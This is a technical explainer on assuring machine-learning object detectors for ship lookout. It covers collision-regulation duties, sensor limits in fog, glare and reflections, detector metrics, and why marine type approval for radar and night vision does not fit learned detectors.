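# Assuring machine-learning perception for ship situational awareness

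## What a ship must detect and what learned detectors do

Machine-learning perception for ships is software that finds and classifies the objects around a vessel. It uses data from cameras, thermal imagers (which form images from heat) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Shipowners install it to help the crew keep a lookout or to supply data to an autonomous navigation system. Both uses support situational awareness, which means knowing what objects are around the ship, what they are doing and what they are likely to do next. Assuring this software means producing evidence that it does this well enough for people to rely on it. The natural standard is the lookout that every ship already has to keep.

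### The lookout duty

Rule 5 of the *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" appropriate to the conditions. The lookout must be good enough for a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision, including at night and in fog.

A lookout must recognise what kind of vessel lies ahead as well as detect it, because a ship under power must keep out of the way of a vessel that is fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre. At night the lookout relies on patterns of coloured lights. For example, seeing another ship's red and green sidelights ahead at the same time means that she is coming head-on. The lookout must also keep watching an approaching vessel, because the regulations treat a collision risk as present when its compass bearing does not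 appreciably change. Finally, the lookout must listen for fog signals, which a camera cannot detect. A ship that hears one from somewhere ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which she can hold her course, unless she has already established that there is no risk.

*Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements* (Jokela and Kauvo, 2023), written for VTT, Finland's technical research centre, collects other rules that add to the list of things to detect. Under STCW, the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, the lookout must also detect ships and aircraft in distress, shipwrecked people, wrecks and debris. The objects therefore range in size from a container ship several hundred metres long to a person's head between waves.

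### What eyes, radar, AIS and charts contribute

A person on the bridge can tell a trawler with its nets out from one heading home, and can make sense of something they have never seen before. But people tire, and they see little in darkness or fog.

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. It gives range and bearing in the dark and in fog, and a tracking aid can work out from successive echoes whether another ship is on a collision course. Radar does not show what the object is, and weak echoes disappear among the reflections from waves. The collision regulations require radar users to allow for small vessels, ice and floating objects that the set may not detect at an adequate range, and forbid assumptions based on "scanty radar information".

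Charts cover what stays put: coastlines, depths, rocks, buoys. They hold nothing about traffic or about anything adrift.

AIS, the Automatic Identification System, works by cooperation. Each ship that carries it broadcasts her identity, type, position, course and speed by radio, and every receiver in range can display them, even for a ship hidden behind a headland. The carriage rules stand in regulation 19 of IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002), the navigation chapter of the Safety of Life at Sea convention; IMO is the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. Three groups must carry AIS:

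- ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages (gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not her weight);
- cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards that stay on domestic voyages;
- passenger ships of any size.

Not every ship in these groups has to carry AIS. The chapter exempts warships, and it lets each Administration, the government of the state whose flag a ship flies, decide how far regulation 19 applies to fishing vessels, to ships below 150 gross tonnage and to ships below 500 gross tonnage that make no international voyages. A small domestic ferry may therefore be exempt from a rule worded to cover all passenger ships. Most of the boats that a ship meets near a coast are below the thresholds. RYA's *Automatic identification system (AIS)*, a page for boat owners from Britain's Royal Yachting Association, confirms that small commercial vessels and cruising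 yachts need not carry AIS, though some choose to. Swimmers, logs and lost containers do not carry it.

A ship that has AIS must keep it running, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*, except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information. The data are only what the other ship reports about herself, and a false position looks like a true one. In May 2026 IMO decided to allow VDES, a more secure system, as an alternative to AIS from 1 January 2028, partly because it reduces the risk of false positions being sent deliberately (spoofing), according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

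Cameras are most promising for detecting what radar, AIS and charts miss. The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, published in the digital library of BSH, Germany's maritime and hydrographic agency, credits them with a decisive advantage over AIS and radar in detecting obstacles and ships, and gives floating containers and unmapped land as examples. That judgement is about what a camera can record, not whether software can then find the container in the image.

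### How a learned detector differs from programmed software

Much navigation software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The bearing test is easy to program because the software only has to measure the bearing every few seconds and warn if it has barely changed. An inspector can read the code and see why it gave a warning.

Nobody has managed to write a comparable rule for what a boat looks like. A camera image is a grid of numbers, several for each pixel, and the same boat produces quite different numbers in sunshine and in rain, or from the side and from ahead. A learned detector instead learns from a large collection of images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around the boats. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with, typically, millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the detector proposes boxes for an image, and the training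 program measures how far they are from the ones people drew and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the maker normally freezes the weights and installs the detector. The weights contain what the detector has learned about boats, but an engineer cannot read them as rules.

The trials that Jokela and Kauvo describe show that a detector's performance depends so much on its training images that changing them in effect makes a different product. In February and March 2023, VTT filmed the sea from the Harmaja pilot station near Helsinki and analysed the video with YOLOv5, a widely used detector. They ran it once with its standard training and once with training on images of vessels. The version trained on vessels did better, though Jokela and Kauvo do not say by how much.

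### Misses, false alarms and scores

If an image contains ten boats, a detector might draw ten boxes, eight on boats and two on wave crests. The two boats without boxes are misses, so the miss rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. Engineers often quote the complement, 80%, which is called recall. The two boxes on wave crests are false alarms. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, here 8 in 10, or 80%. Recall and precision are equal only by coincidence. With twelve boxes on wave crests instead of two, recall would stay at 80% but precision would drop to 8 in 20, or 40%. On a bridge, the false alarm rate per hour is more informative. If those two boxes were the only false ones in half an hour, the rate would be four an hour.

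Scoring a detector also requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a boat. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and a common threshold for a match is 0.5. Small position errors matter more for distant objects because their boxes are smaller. In the Harmaja trials, the smallest box around the ferry *MyStar*, 19 kilometres away, measured 7 by 11 pixels. If a predicted box of that size is three pixels too far to one side, the two boxes share 44 of the 110 pixels they cover, giving an IoU of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, this counts as one miss and one false alarm, even though the ship was detected. For a box ten times as wide and high, the same error gives an IoU of about 0.92.

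Each box comes with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the maker or user sets a threshold below which the system shows nothing. Let the eight correct boxes in the example score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.38, and the two false ones 0.74 and 0.44. The threshold then decides how good the detector appears:

| Threshold | Boxes shown | Boats found | Boats missed | False boxes |
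|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The score is also not a probability. VTT's specially trained detector gave *MyStar*, a ship of more than 50,000 gross tonnage, a score of 0.38 in clear weather, and gave another ferry 0.67 at 20 kilometres. A threshold of 0.5 would have discarded *MyStar* and kept the other ferry. Finding out how often detections with scores near 0.38 are right would require collecting many of them and counting the correct ones.

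Mean average precision (mAP) summarises a detector's performance at all score thresholds in one number. Researchers go down the list of boxes from the highest score to the lowest and note the precision each time the detector finds another boat. In the example, precision is 100% for the first five boats, then 6 in 7, 7 in 8 and 8 in 10 for the next three. The two boats the detector never found count as zero, so the average over all ten is about 0.75. Researchers calculate this average for each class of object and take the mean over the classes, often over several IoU pass marks as well. mAP is useful for comparing two detectors on the same images, but it is a poor guide to safety because, within a class, a kayak right ahead counts no more than one far astern.

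These figures all count objects in single images, whereas a ship approaches an object over minutes. Jokela and Kauvo propose that an electronic lookout, a sensor and software system meant to support or replace the human one, should detect each object 80% of the time. They adapted the figure from IMO's radar standard, which specifies that a target should be indicated in at least 8 scans out of 10. In video at 25 frames a second, missing 20% of frames would do no harm if the misses were scattered. But a system could also meet the figure by detecting a kayak for the first four minutes of a five-minute approach and losing it for the last. The encounter is therefore a more useful unit. It covers one approach to one object, from the moment the object could be seen until the ship has passed it. A miss is then an encounter in which the system does not report the object in time for the ship to act.

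### Advice to the crew, or input to an autonomous ship

In the advisory use, the detector marks objects on a screen or sounds an alarm, and the officer of the watch decides what to do. The officer must still keep a look-out under Rule 5, by eye and by radar, and so may notice an object that the detector misses. Suppose that the detector misses the object in one encounter in 20 and the officer in one in 50. If they failed independently, both would miss it in one encounter in 1,000. Real failures tend to coincide, because low sun that washes out the camera image also dazzles the officer, and an officer who has come to trust the screen may look out of the window less. False alarms add to the problem, because a crew that hears too many stops paying attention to them.

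An autonomous navigation system acts on the detector's output. If the detector misses a small boat, and neither radar nor AIS reports it, the route-planning software treats that water as empty, and nobody is on the bridge to correct the error. A false alarm can also make the ship swerve to avoid a wave crest. This may mislead a nearby ship, because when two ships meet and one has to give way, the collision regulations require the other to keep its course and speed.

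Some systems fall between these two uses. Jokela and Kauvo envisage an electronic lookout that helps the officer offshore in good weather, and also one that replaces the human lookout for certain periods so that fewer people are needed on the bridge. In the second arrangement, the ship still has a crew but no longer has the person most likely to notice what the detector misses. Rule 5 puts the duty to keep a lookout on the vessel and does not specify a person. The watchkeeping guidance that IMO adopted in 1973 is more restrictive. It assumes a person who can give the lookout full attention, and lets the officer do the job alone only in daylight and after a careful assessment.

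### Who makes, approves and sets standards

Several parties share the responsibility. The maker collects the training images, trains the detector and sells the system. IMO adopts conventions and performance standards but does not approve individual products. Under IMO's regulation 18, the Administration must approve the design, or type, of the navigation equipment that SOLAS requires, so that each unit does not have to repeat the full tests. The list of required equipment in the 2002 text includes radar, AIS and charts but no camera-based detector.

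The fourth party is the classification society, a body such as DNV or ClassNK that sets technical rules for ships and certifies that they comply. Administrations also authorise these societies to act for them as Recognized Organizations. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes IMO's audits of the societies' construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers, but these audits do not cover learned detectors. IMO's non-mandatory MASS Code for ships that steer themselves took effect on 1 July 2026. According to DNV, it also covers single autonomous functions on crewed cargo ships.

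Buyers currently depend heavily on manufacturers' claims. The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* compares eleven products from firms such as Avikus, Orca AI and Wärtsilä, using the manufacturers' public descriptions, which it warns may be biased and incomplete. It found no independent comparison of the devices on the market.

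## How camera and lidar data become detected objects at sea

In 2023 BSH examined 26 camera-based systems for ships and found a daylight camera in 25, night vision in 11 and AI-based object detection in 15. Before a system with object detection can report an object, it steadies the image, runs the detector, works out the object's bearing and range, and links successive detections into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and motion. An error at one step carries over into the later ones.

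One boat serves as the example for all these steps. It is 10 metres long, rises 2 metres above the water, and lies side-on 1,000 metres away, 5 degrees to starboard. The camera is 20 metres above the sea and has 70 pixels per degree of view, the minimum that Jokela and Kauvo set for an electronic lookout. In the image, the boat is about 40 pixels wide and 8 pixels high.

### What each sensor measures

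Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare shipboard sensors by resolution, range and sources of interference. For cameras and lidar, their comparison comes to this:

| Sensor | What it measures | Resolution | Range | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Visible light | About 1,000 to 4,000 pixels across | Medium | Darkness, glare, haze, rain, snow |
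| Long-wave thermal camera | Heat radiation | 640 × 512 pixels | Medium | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain |
| Lidar | Travel time of laser pulses | About 2 cm in range | Short to medium | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections from the water |

Each pixel of a daylight camera records how much red, green and blue light arrives from one direction. The image therefore gives colour, which distinguishes a port sidelight from a starboard one, and bearing, but not distance. *Nya sensorer* (Rylander, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), a Swedish study of car sensors on ships, describes a test in which a full-HD camera with 30-times zoom detected a boat at 6.8 kilometres, compared with a calculated 5.8 kilometres for a human lookout. However, zooming in narrows the field of view. Jokela and Kauvo require 70 pixels per degree, a 120-degree forward view and at least 400 lux of light, roughly the level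 at sunrise or sunset. A full-HD image is 1,920 pixels wide, so at 70 pixels per degree it covers only 27 degrees, and the 120-degree view would take five such cameras. At night, LED navigation lights can flicker too fast for the eye to notice, and a camera whose exposures fall between the flashes may record a light that looks steady as blinking or dark.

A long-wave thermal camera records the infrared radiation, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, that objects give off because they are warm. It needs no light, so a person or a warm engine stands out against a cold sea at night. But it cannot distinguish a red sidelight from a green one, and a log that has drifted long enough to reach the temperature of the water is almost invisible. Thermal images also look different from the colour photographs used to train most detectors. The *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026)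 runs a separate competition for detecting objects in thermal images.

Lidar measures distance by timing a light pulse's return, which takes 0.4 microseconds for an object 60 metres away. Rylander and colleagues put the accuracy of car lidars at 2 to 3 centimetres and their range below 200 metres, so the boat in the example is far out of reach. In 2020 they mounted a Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar with 16 beams, about 3 metres above the water on a pilot boat near Gothenburg. They expected it to detect a boat under 12 metres long at 60 metres in good conditions, but a rubber dinghy 20 metres away fell between the scan lines and returned just a few points. The beams lie 2 degrees apart vertically, which leaves gaps of 0.7 metres at 20 metres and 2.1 metres at 60 metres. Lidar is therefore mainly a sensor for harbours and short crossings. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels*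 (2025) describes it as one of the most common sensors on autonomous ferries, which may have to avoid a kayak that turns into their path close to the quay.

### Steadying the image

The camera rolls and pitches with the ship. At 70 pixels per degree, one degree of pitch shifts the image by almost nine times the height of the example boat. A motorised mount, moving parts in the lens, or software that shifts and rotates each frame can counter this movement. The system needs the camera's attitude, meaning its roll and pitch, to correct the image and later to calculate range. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), a package of gyroscopes and accelerometers, can measure attitude. Software can also find the horizon in the image and calculate attitude from its height and tilt.

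Estimating the horizon from an IMU and finding it in the image both produce errors. *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (2018) reports tests on a small unmanned boat in which filtering inside the IMU made the estimated horizon lag behind the true one when the boat moved abruptly. In those sequences, the software that used the IMU produced 41 false detections, compared with 2 for an older version without it. The sequences contained only one real obstacle, so they barely test for missed obstacles. The image-based method in *MSCM-LiFe* (2017) placed the horizon within 10 pixels of the right height in 80% of frames. Jokela and Kauvo restrict their electronic lookout to wind of Beaufort force 3 or less and expect new stabilisation problems from force 4, only a moderate breeze.

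### Boxes and masks

A typical box detector starts with many candidate boxes spread over the image. For each candidate, the network calculates a correction to the position and size and a score for each class of object. A one-stage detector such as YOLO does all this in a single pass. A two-stage detector first selects promising regions, then refines and classifies them. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (Feng, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one-stage detectors are better suited to onboard computers because they are faster. It describes two-stage detectors as generally placing boxes more precisely and coping better with low contrast, but needing more computing.

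A detector's raw output contains far more boxes than objects. Yalcin and Ekenel (2024), in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*, ran the modern detector Co-DETR on 152 photographs containing 490 boats. With no score threshold, it found 483 of the boats but produced 14,120 false boxes. A threshold of 0.3 cut the false boxes to 344 and the boats found to 428.

Many detectors also place several boxes on the same boat. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. This can delete a real boat's box. For example, if a second boat of the same size appears partly behind the first, 10 pixels to the right, their boxes might share 30 of the 50 columns of pixels they cover, giving an IoU of 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software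 removes the second boat as a duplicate until the two move far enough apart in the image.

A segmentation network instead labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle, and the software then groups neighbouring obstacle pixels into objects. The resulting mask follows the object's outline and shows where the open water ends, and the network does not need to identify the type of object (a later section covers unknown obstacles). BSH adds that segmentation can supply the horizon line and the ship's inclination. Segmentation is weak at separating neighbouring objects. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (2015) gives an example in which several nearby obstacles merged into the edge of the water, as if part of the shore. *LaRS* (2023), a benchmark that compares 27 segmentation methods, still lists separating individual objects among the improvements needed.

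### Bearing and range from one camera

Bearing is the easier of the two. The example boat appears 350 pixels to the right of the image centre, and 350 divided by 70 is 5 degrees. Adding the ship's heading gives the compass bearing. (A real lens distorts the image slightly, so the maker has to calibrate it.)

To find the range, the software uses the point where the boat meets the water. The line of sight from the camera to that point slopes down at an angle θ below the horizontal. The camera's height h, the range R across the water and the line of sight form a right-angled triangle, in which tan θ = h / R. It follows that

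R = h / tan θ

For the example boat, θ is 1.146 degrees, or about 80 pixels below the horizontal. Now suppose that the system's estimate of the camera's attitude is wrong by 0.1 degree, or 7 pixels:

| True range | True angle | Range if the angle reads 0.1° too large | Range if the angle reads 0.1° too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1.146° | about 920 m | about 1,096 m |
| 3,000 m | 0.382° | about 2,380 m | about 4,060 m |

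These figures ignore the Earth's curvature, which alone would make the formula underestimate the range by about 4 metres at 1,000 metres and about 100 metres at 3,000. For small errors, the range error is roughly R²/h times the angle error in radians. Tripling the range therefore makes the error about nine times as large, while doubling the camera's height halves it. The larger errors are also the more dangerous ones, because they make the boat appear farther away than it is.

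An error of 0.1 degree is easy to make. On the example camera, the 10-pixel accuracy that *MSCM-LiFe* achieved in most frames would correspond to 0.14 degrees. *Marine vessel tracking using a monocular camera* (2021) reports a fitted horizon within 5 pixels of the real one, which on the same camera would mean about 60 metres of range error at 1,000 metres. The visible horizon also lies below the horizontal, by about 0.14 degrees from 20 metres up. Without a correction for this, the software would place the boat at about 1,140 metres instead of 1,000. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering with Partial Orientation Measurement Integration* (2025) includes such a correction. The detector also has to put the bottom of the box exactly on the waterline, because an error of one pixel changes the range by about 12 metres at 1,000 metres and by about 110 metres at 3,000.

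With a second camera, the software does not need the object's angle below the horizon. It calculates distance from the spacing of the cameras and how far the object shifts between the two images. Rylander and colleagues cite a test with an error of 0.55 metres at 60 metres. The shift shrinks with distance, so stereo works best close to the ship. A network can also learn to estimate distance from a single image, but its estimates may still depend on attitude. In experiments with road images, *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) found that a network called MonoDepth estimated distance from an obstacle's vertical position in the image and only partly allowed for changes in camera pitch. According to the *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025), general networks of this kind are also inaccurate for small, distant objects. The workshop therefore supplied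 about 3,000 training examples of buoys, with distances calculated from the chart and the ship's satellite position.

### From detections to a track

The tracking software predicts where the boat should appear in the next frame, looks for a detection near there and corrects its estimate. It usually starts a track only after several matches and drops it after several misses, so a glint lasting one frame does not reach the display. Averaging over many frames also reduces random errors, but it does not remove the error from a camera mounted 0.1 degree out of alignment, which is the same in every frame.

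The resulting track has a precise bearing but a poor range. At 1,000 metres, a 0.1 degree error in bearing shifts the boat's estimated position less than 2 metres sideways, but the same error in pitch shifts it about 90 metres towards or away from the ship. A boat approaching at 10 knots comes only 51 metres closer in ten seconds, so two range readings taken ten seconds apart could make it appear to be moving away. A camera is much better at checking whether a bearing stays constant, which is the test for collision risk in the regulations, than at predicting when two vessels will meet. A later section covers combining the camera's bearing with the range from radar.

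### When the signal is lost

Conditions at sea can make this chain fail in two ways. The signal may be lost, so that the sensor's data no longer contain the object. Or the software may misread data that do contain the object, or that contain something resembling an obstacle. More training can correct only the second kind of failure.

Training can help a detector find a boat in fog only if the image still records some contrast between the boat and its background. Feng and colleagues use the standard law that contrast decays exponentially with distance, and define visibility V as the distance at which 2% of it remains. The share left at distance d is 0.02 to the power d/V. With a visibility of 2,000 metres, the example boat keeps 14% of its contrast at 1,000 metres but only 0.3% at 3,000. An ordinary digital image stores 256 levels of brightness. If the boat differs from its background by 100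 levels in clear air, it differs by 14 levels at 1,000 metres, and a detector can learn to use that difference by training on hazy images. At 3,000 metres the difference is about 0.3 of a level, which is lost in rounding and can't be restored by software that sharpens hazy images.

Detection can start to fail long before fog is dense. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a test on drone images in which the fog thickened in steps. The lightest fog caused about a third of the total loss in mean average precision (mAP), and the first three steps caused about 70%. As contrast fell, detections dropped below the confidence threshold. Ships have different shapes and backgrounds, so the figures may not apply to them, but the result is a reason to test in light fog too, not only in clear air and thick fog. In the Harmaja trials, Jokela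 and Kauvo recorded in all kinds of weather but tested detection only on clear-weather images, so the trials don't show how fog affects it. Thermal cameras often reach farther through haze, but they lose much of this advantage in dense fog because the droplets can be as large as the wavelength these cameras use.

Rain adds bright streaks to the image, and snowflakes cover parts of it. Drops on the camera window blur whole patches, and dried salt scatters sunlight into the lens. Jokela and Kauvo list a wiper and a nitrogen-filled housing, which prevents fogging, as optional features. They also mention a learned method for removing water drops from images. Such a method has to fill the blurred patch with plausible content, which at sea will often be empty water, even if a boat was there. Rylander and colleagues found little information on how spray, salt and ice affect any of these sensors,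 so it is hard to say how much salt reduces detection.

Glare and movement can also erase the signal. When the camera faces a low sun, pixels in the glare reach their maximum value, and a boat there becomes the same white as the water around it. Jokela and Kauvo require the system to monitor its own performance and tell the officer when this happens. Movement smears the image during the exposure. If the ship pitches at 5 degrees per second, a 0.01-second exposure smears the example boat over 3.5 pixels, nearly half its height. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but lets in less light, so the problem is worst at dusk.

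Lidar loses most of its signal over water even in good weather. *Solgenia* (2025), which describes an autonomous test boat, reports that water absorbs most of the laser beams, and Rylander and colleagues explain that the surface also reflects light away from the sensor. The effect is strong at shallow angles. In *A Comparison of Full-Scale Experimental Measurements and Computational Predictions* (2014), a lidar 12 metres above the water could measure a strip of waves only about 20 metres wide. Rylander and colleagues point out that this signal loss helps with finding obstacles, because a floating log or container gives returns while the water around it gives almost none. But a missing return does not prove that the water is clear, because an inflatable lying between two beams also gives no return.

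### When the signal is misread

Small glints of sunlight look like small objects, and a broad patch of glitter under a low sun can look like one large obstacle. In the glitter sequences of *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation*, the software found 137 of 142 obstacles but also reported 975 that did not exist. Adding a second camera and discarding every detection that did not match in both views cut the false detections to 14 and lost only one real obstacle. Over all the sequences, the same check cut false detections from 1,708 to 82 but raised the number of missed obstacles from 206 to 271 out of 888, or from 23% to 31%. The discarded detections included a small, distant buoy.

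Foam can pass the stereo check because it is physically present and looks the same to both cameras. According to *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* (2020), earlier segmentation methods failed on wakes, foam, glitter and reflections because they relied on simple image features. A deep network can learn more complex features from examples, so training can reduce these errors.

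Lidar has a similar problem because wave crests, wake and spray sometimes reflect its beam. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) reports that on a calm river, deleting all returns that did not come from land helped researchers estimate a vessel's own movement from lidar. In coastal waters, false returns mattered less than the shortage of returns from the distant shore. False returns are probably a bigger problem for obstacle detection, because a single cluster of spray ahead can look like something to avoid.

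Reflections in calm water are the best-measured cause of misreadings. Yalcin and Ekenel used software to paint out the reflections in their photographs and ran the same detectors on both versions. Removing the reflections raised mAP by 1.2 to 9.6 points for seven conventional detectors but lowered it slightly for Co-DETR, perhaps because the painting had changed the outlines of some boats. Some false boxes enclosed only the reflection, while others enclosed both the boat and its reflection. A box that encloses both also makes the estimated range too short. If it extends 8 pixels too far down on the example boat, the formula gives about 910 metres instead of 1,000.

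Yalcin and Ekenel then tested whether training on marine images would help. They retrained one detector on LaRS, and the mAP it lost to reflections fell from 8.3 points to 4.0. When they counted only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.75, the loss hardly changed, falling from 12.7 points to 12.1. This small improvement is weak evidence against training as a solution, because LaRS contains few highly reflective scenes for the detector to learn from.

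## What marine type approval tests and why a learned detector does not fit

A manufacturer can retrain a detector to cope better with glare or reflections, but someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough to install on a ship. For radar and much other bridge equipment, an approval body decides this through type approval. It checks one unit against a fixed standard and then accepts every copy of the same design.

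### From performance standard to certificate

IMO first adopts a performance standard describing what a kind of equipment must do. A standards organisation, usually the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), then writes a test standard that specifies the measurements to make and the results required. The maker has laboratories test a specimen and submits their reports. If the results meet the standard, the Administration, or a classification society acting for it, issues a certificate valid for a limited period.

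DNV (2025) issued such a certificate for VisionMaster Net, a Sperry Marine system that manages the alerts from a ship's bridge equipment. The product is conventional: computers, screens, a control panel and a network switch, running programmed software. Its certificate shows each step of the procedure:

| Step | VisionMaster Net |
|---|---|
| IMO performance standards | MSC.302(87) for bridge alerts, MSC.191(79) for displays, A.694(17) for general requirements |
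| Test standards | IEC 62923 for alerts, IEC 62288 for displays, IEC 61162 for data connections, IEC 60945 for environmental tests |
| Specimen tests | 35 listed reports, certificates and manuals |
| Certificate | Issued on 25 February 2025; covers installation on all ships classed by DNV |
| Validity | Until 11 February 2029, with assessments after 2 and 3.5 years |
| Changes | "Any significant change in design or construction may render this Certificate invalid" |

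A system installed in 2028 keeps its approval when the certificate expires in 2029, because the expiry date does not affect units already on ships. At the assessments before the certificate expires, DNV checks that the factory still meets the agreed quality conditions and that nobody has changed the design, components or materials without DNV's appraisal.

Of the 35 documents, 19 concern environmental conditions, electromagnetic interference or the safe distance from a magnetic compass. Six concern how the software performs. Some of the evidence is old, such as a 2009 report on the network switch, which still counts because the switch model has not changed.

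Software changes more often than switches, and the certificate apparently allows for minor releases by listing VisionMaster Net as version 5.0.x. Two of the software reports compare a release with an earlier version, so the maker could concentrate on what had changed. This works well for programmed software because an engineer can list the functions that a change affects and retest them.

### Why the procedure works for radar

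The current radar standard is resolution MSC.192(79), IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004). It applies to radar installed from 1 July 2008 and names the objects that a set must detect, with a minimum range for each. Marine radars use two frequency bands. X-band, around 9 gigahertz, separates nearby objects better, while S-band, around 3 gigahertz, copes better with rain and waves. For objects other than shorelines, the requirements are:

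| Target | Height above sea | Radar cross-section, X-band | Range, X-band | Range, S-band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 m | not given | 11 nautical miles | 11 nautical miles |
| Ship over 500 gross tonnage | 5 m | not given | 8 | 8 |
| Small vessel with radar reflector | 4 m | 7.5 m² | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Buoy with corner reflector | 3.5 m | 10 m² | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Typical navigation buoy | 3.5 m | 5 m² | 4.6 | 3.0 |
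| 10-metre vessel without reflector | 2 m | 2.5 m² | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Typical channel marker | 1 m | 1 m² | 2.0 | 1.0 |

To count as detecting a target at each specified range, the radar must indicate it in at least 8 of 10 scans, with a false alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. These figures apply with the antenna 15 metres above the sea and no interfering echoes from waves or rain. The maker must meet the requirement with the smallest antenna it supplies. Two laboratories that follow these instructions should therefore reach the same result for the same radar.

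A short list of targets is sufficient because the radar cross-section expresses the strength of an object's echo as an area. A tester can therefore replace a 10-metre boat with a reflector or an electronic signal of equal strength. Engineers can also use the list to draw conclusions about objects that are not on it. Two of the buoys are equally high, with cross-sections of 10 and 5 square metres, and their required X-band ranges differ only slightly, at 4.9 and 4.6 nautical miles. An engineer can expect a buoy of the same height with a cross-section of 7 square metres to have a range between the two. IMO notes beneath the list that real ranges still vary with the weather, the target's material and the direction it faces.

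Waves and rain reduce these ranges, so IMO requires the user manual to state how much performance drops in light rain (4 millimetres an hour), in heavy rain (16 millimetres an hour), in sea states 2 and 5, and in combinations of these. Testers measure the range of first detection in such conditions against a benchmark target. The set must also provide a way to detect a significant drop in its performance from a calibrated level recorded at installation.

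The matching test standard is IEC 62388, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2013). Its first edition (2007) already combined laboratory tests of the radio equipment with trials over the sea, using both physical and simulated targets.

This approach has lasted for more than fifty years. IMO's *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar Equipment* (1971) required a radar to detect a 5,000-ton ship at 7 nautical miles, a 10-metre vessel at 3, and a buoy with an echoing area of about 10 square metres at 2. IMO raised the figures as radars improved, but kept the same kinds of target.

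The list contains no kayak, swimmer or drifting container, so a radar can pass every test and still miss all three. But an officer can look up what the approval covers and see that it does not include small plastic boats.

Radar must also meet IEC 60945, the general standard for bridge electronics, which includes tests for conditions such as vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference. During or after these tests, the laboratory may run a performance check, which the standard defines as a short functional test to confirm that the equipment operates. This is usually enough for a radar, because if the transmitter, receiver and display still work after hours of vibration, there is little reason to think that the set has become worse at detecting buoys in particular.

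### The optical precedent: night vision and the floating target

IMO Resolution MSC.94(72), adopted in 2000, sets a performance standard for one kind of camera, night vision equipment for high-speed craft such as fast ferries. The matching test standard is ISO 16273, *Ships and marine technology* (2020).

The standard uses one test target, a black metal object floating at least half submerged. The part above the water is 1.5 metres long and 0.5 metres high. The equipment must detect it at 600 metres or more with a probability of at least 90%, under starlight with no clouds and no moon. The target must have been in the sea for at least 24 hours, which brings it to roughly the temperature of the water, so stored heat does little to make it visible to a thermal camera. A ferry at 35 knots covers 600 metres in about 33 seconds.

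According to IMO, this single target represents small unlit boats, floating logs, oil drums, containers, buoys, ice, hazardous waves and whales. These look very different, but one target can represent them all because the equipment only has to produce a picture, and a person decides what the picture shows. A camera that can show a small, cold, dark object at 600 metres can probably show a log of the same size.

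The picture needs to contain very little detail. In another clause, which limits how far the image may shift as the ship moves, ISO gives 0.83 milliradians as an example of the angle covered by one detector element. At 600 metres, that angle spans 0.5 metres, so the target would fill 3 by 1 pixels. An observer may notice three odd pixels that stay in one place, but few people could tell from them whether the object is a drum or a buoy.

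ISO also specifies laboratory tests, which for thermal cameras include measuring the minimum temperature difference perceived. An annex gives a method for calculating the range from such measurements, so, as with radar, a physical quantity links laboratory results to performance at sea. Other clauses require the camera to keep working when the craft rolls or pitches by up to 10 degrees, and to have a device that removes salt and spray from the lens.

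### BSH's survey and sea trial

More than half of the camera systems in BSH's 2023 survey included AI-based object detection, but BSH points out that ISO 16273, the night vision standard, does not specify machine-learning features. BSH describes camera systems with AI components as "currently not regulated". Many of these products also use daylight cameras, which the standard does not cover.

In autumn 2023 and spring 2024, BSH ran field tests in the German Bight, off Germany's North Sea coast, to compare an AI-supported system with the night vision equipment already installed on the ships. One test used the SEA.AI Sentry, a camera system with built-in detection, and followed the ISO 16273 sea-trial procedure, which requires the equipment to detect a buoy. BSH reports that the buoy was hard to make out on the screen even for an observer who concentrated on it continuously.

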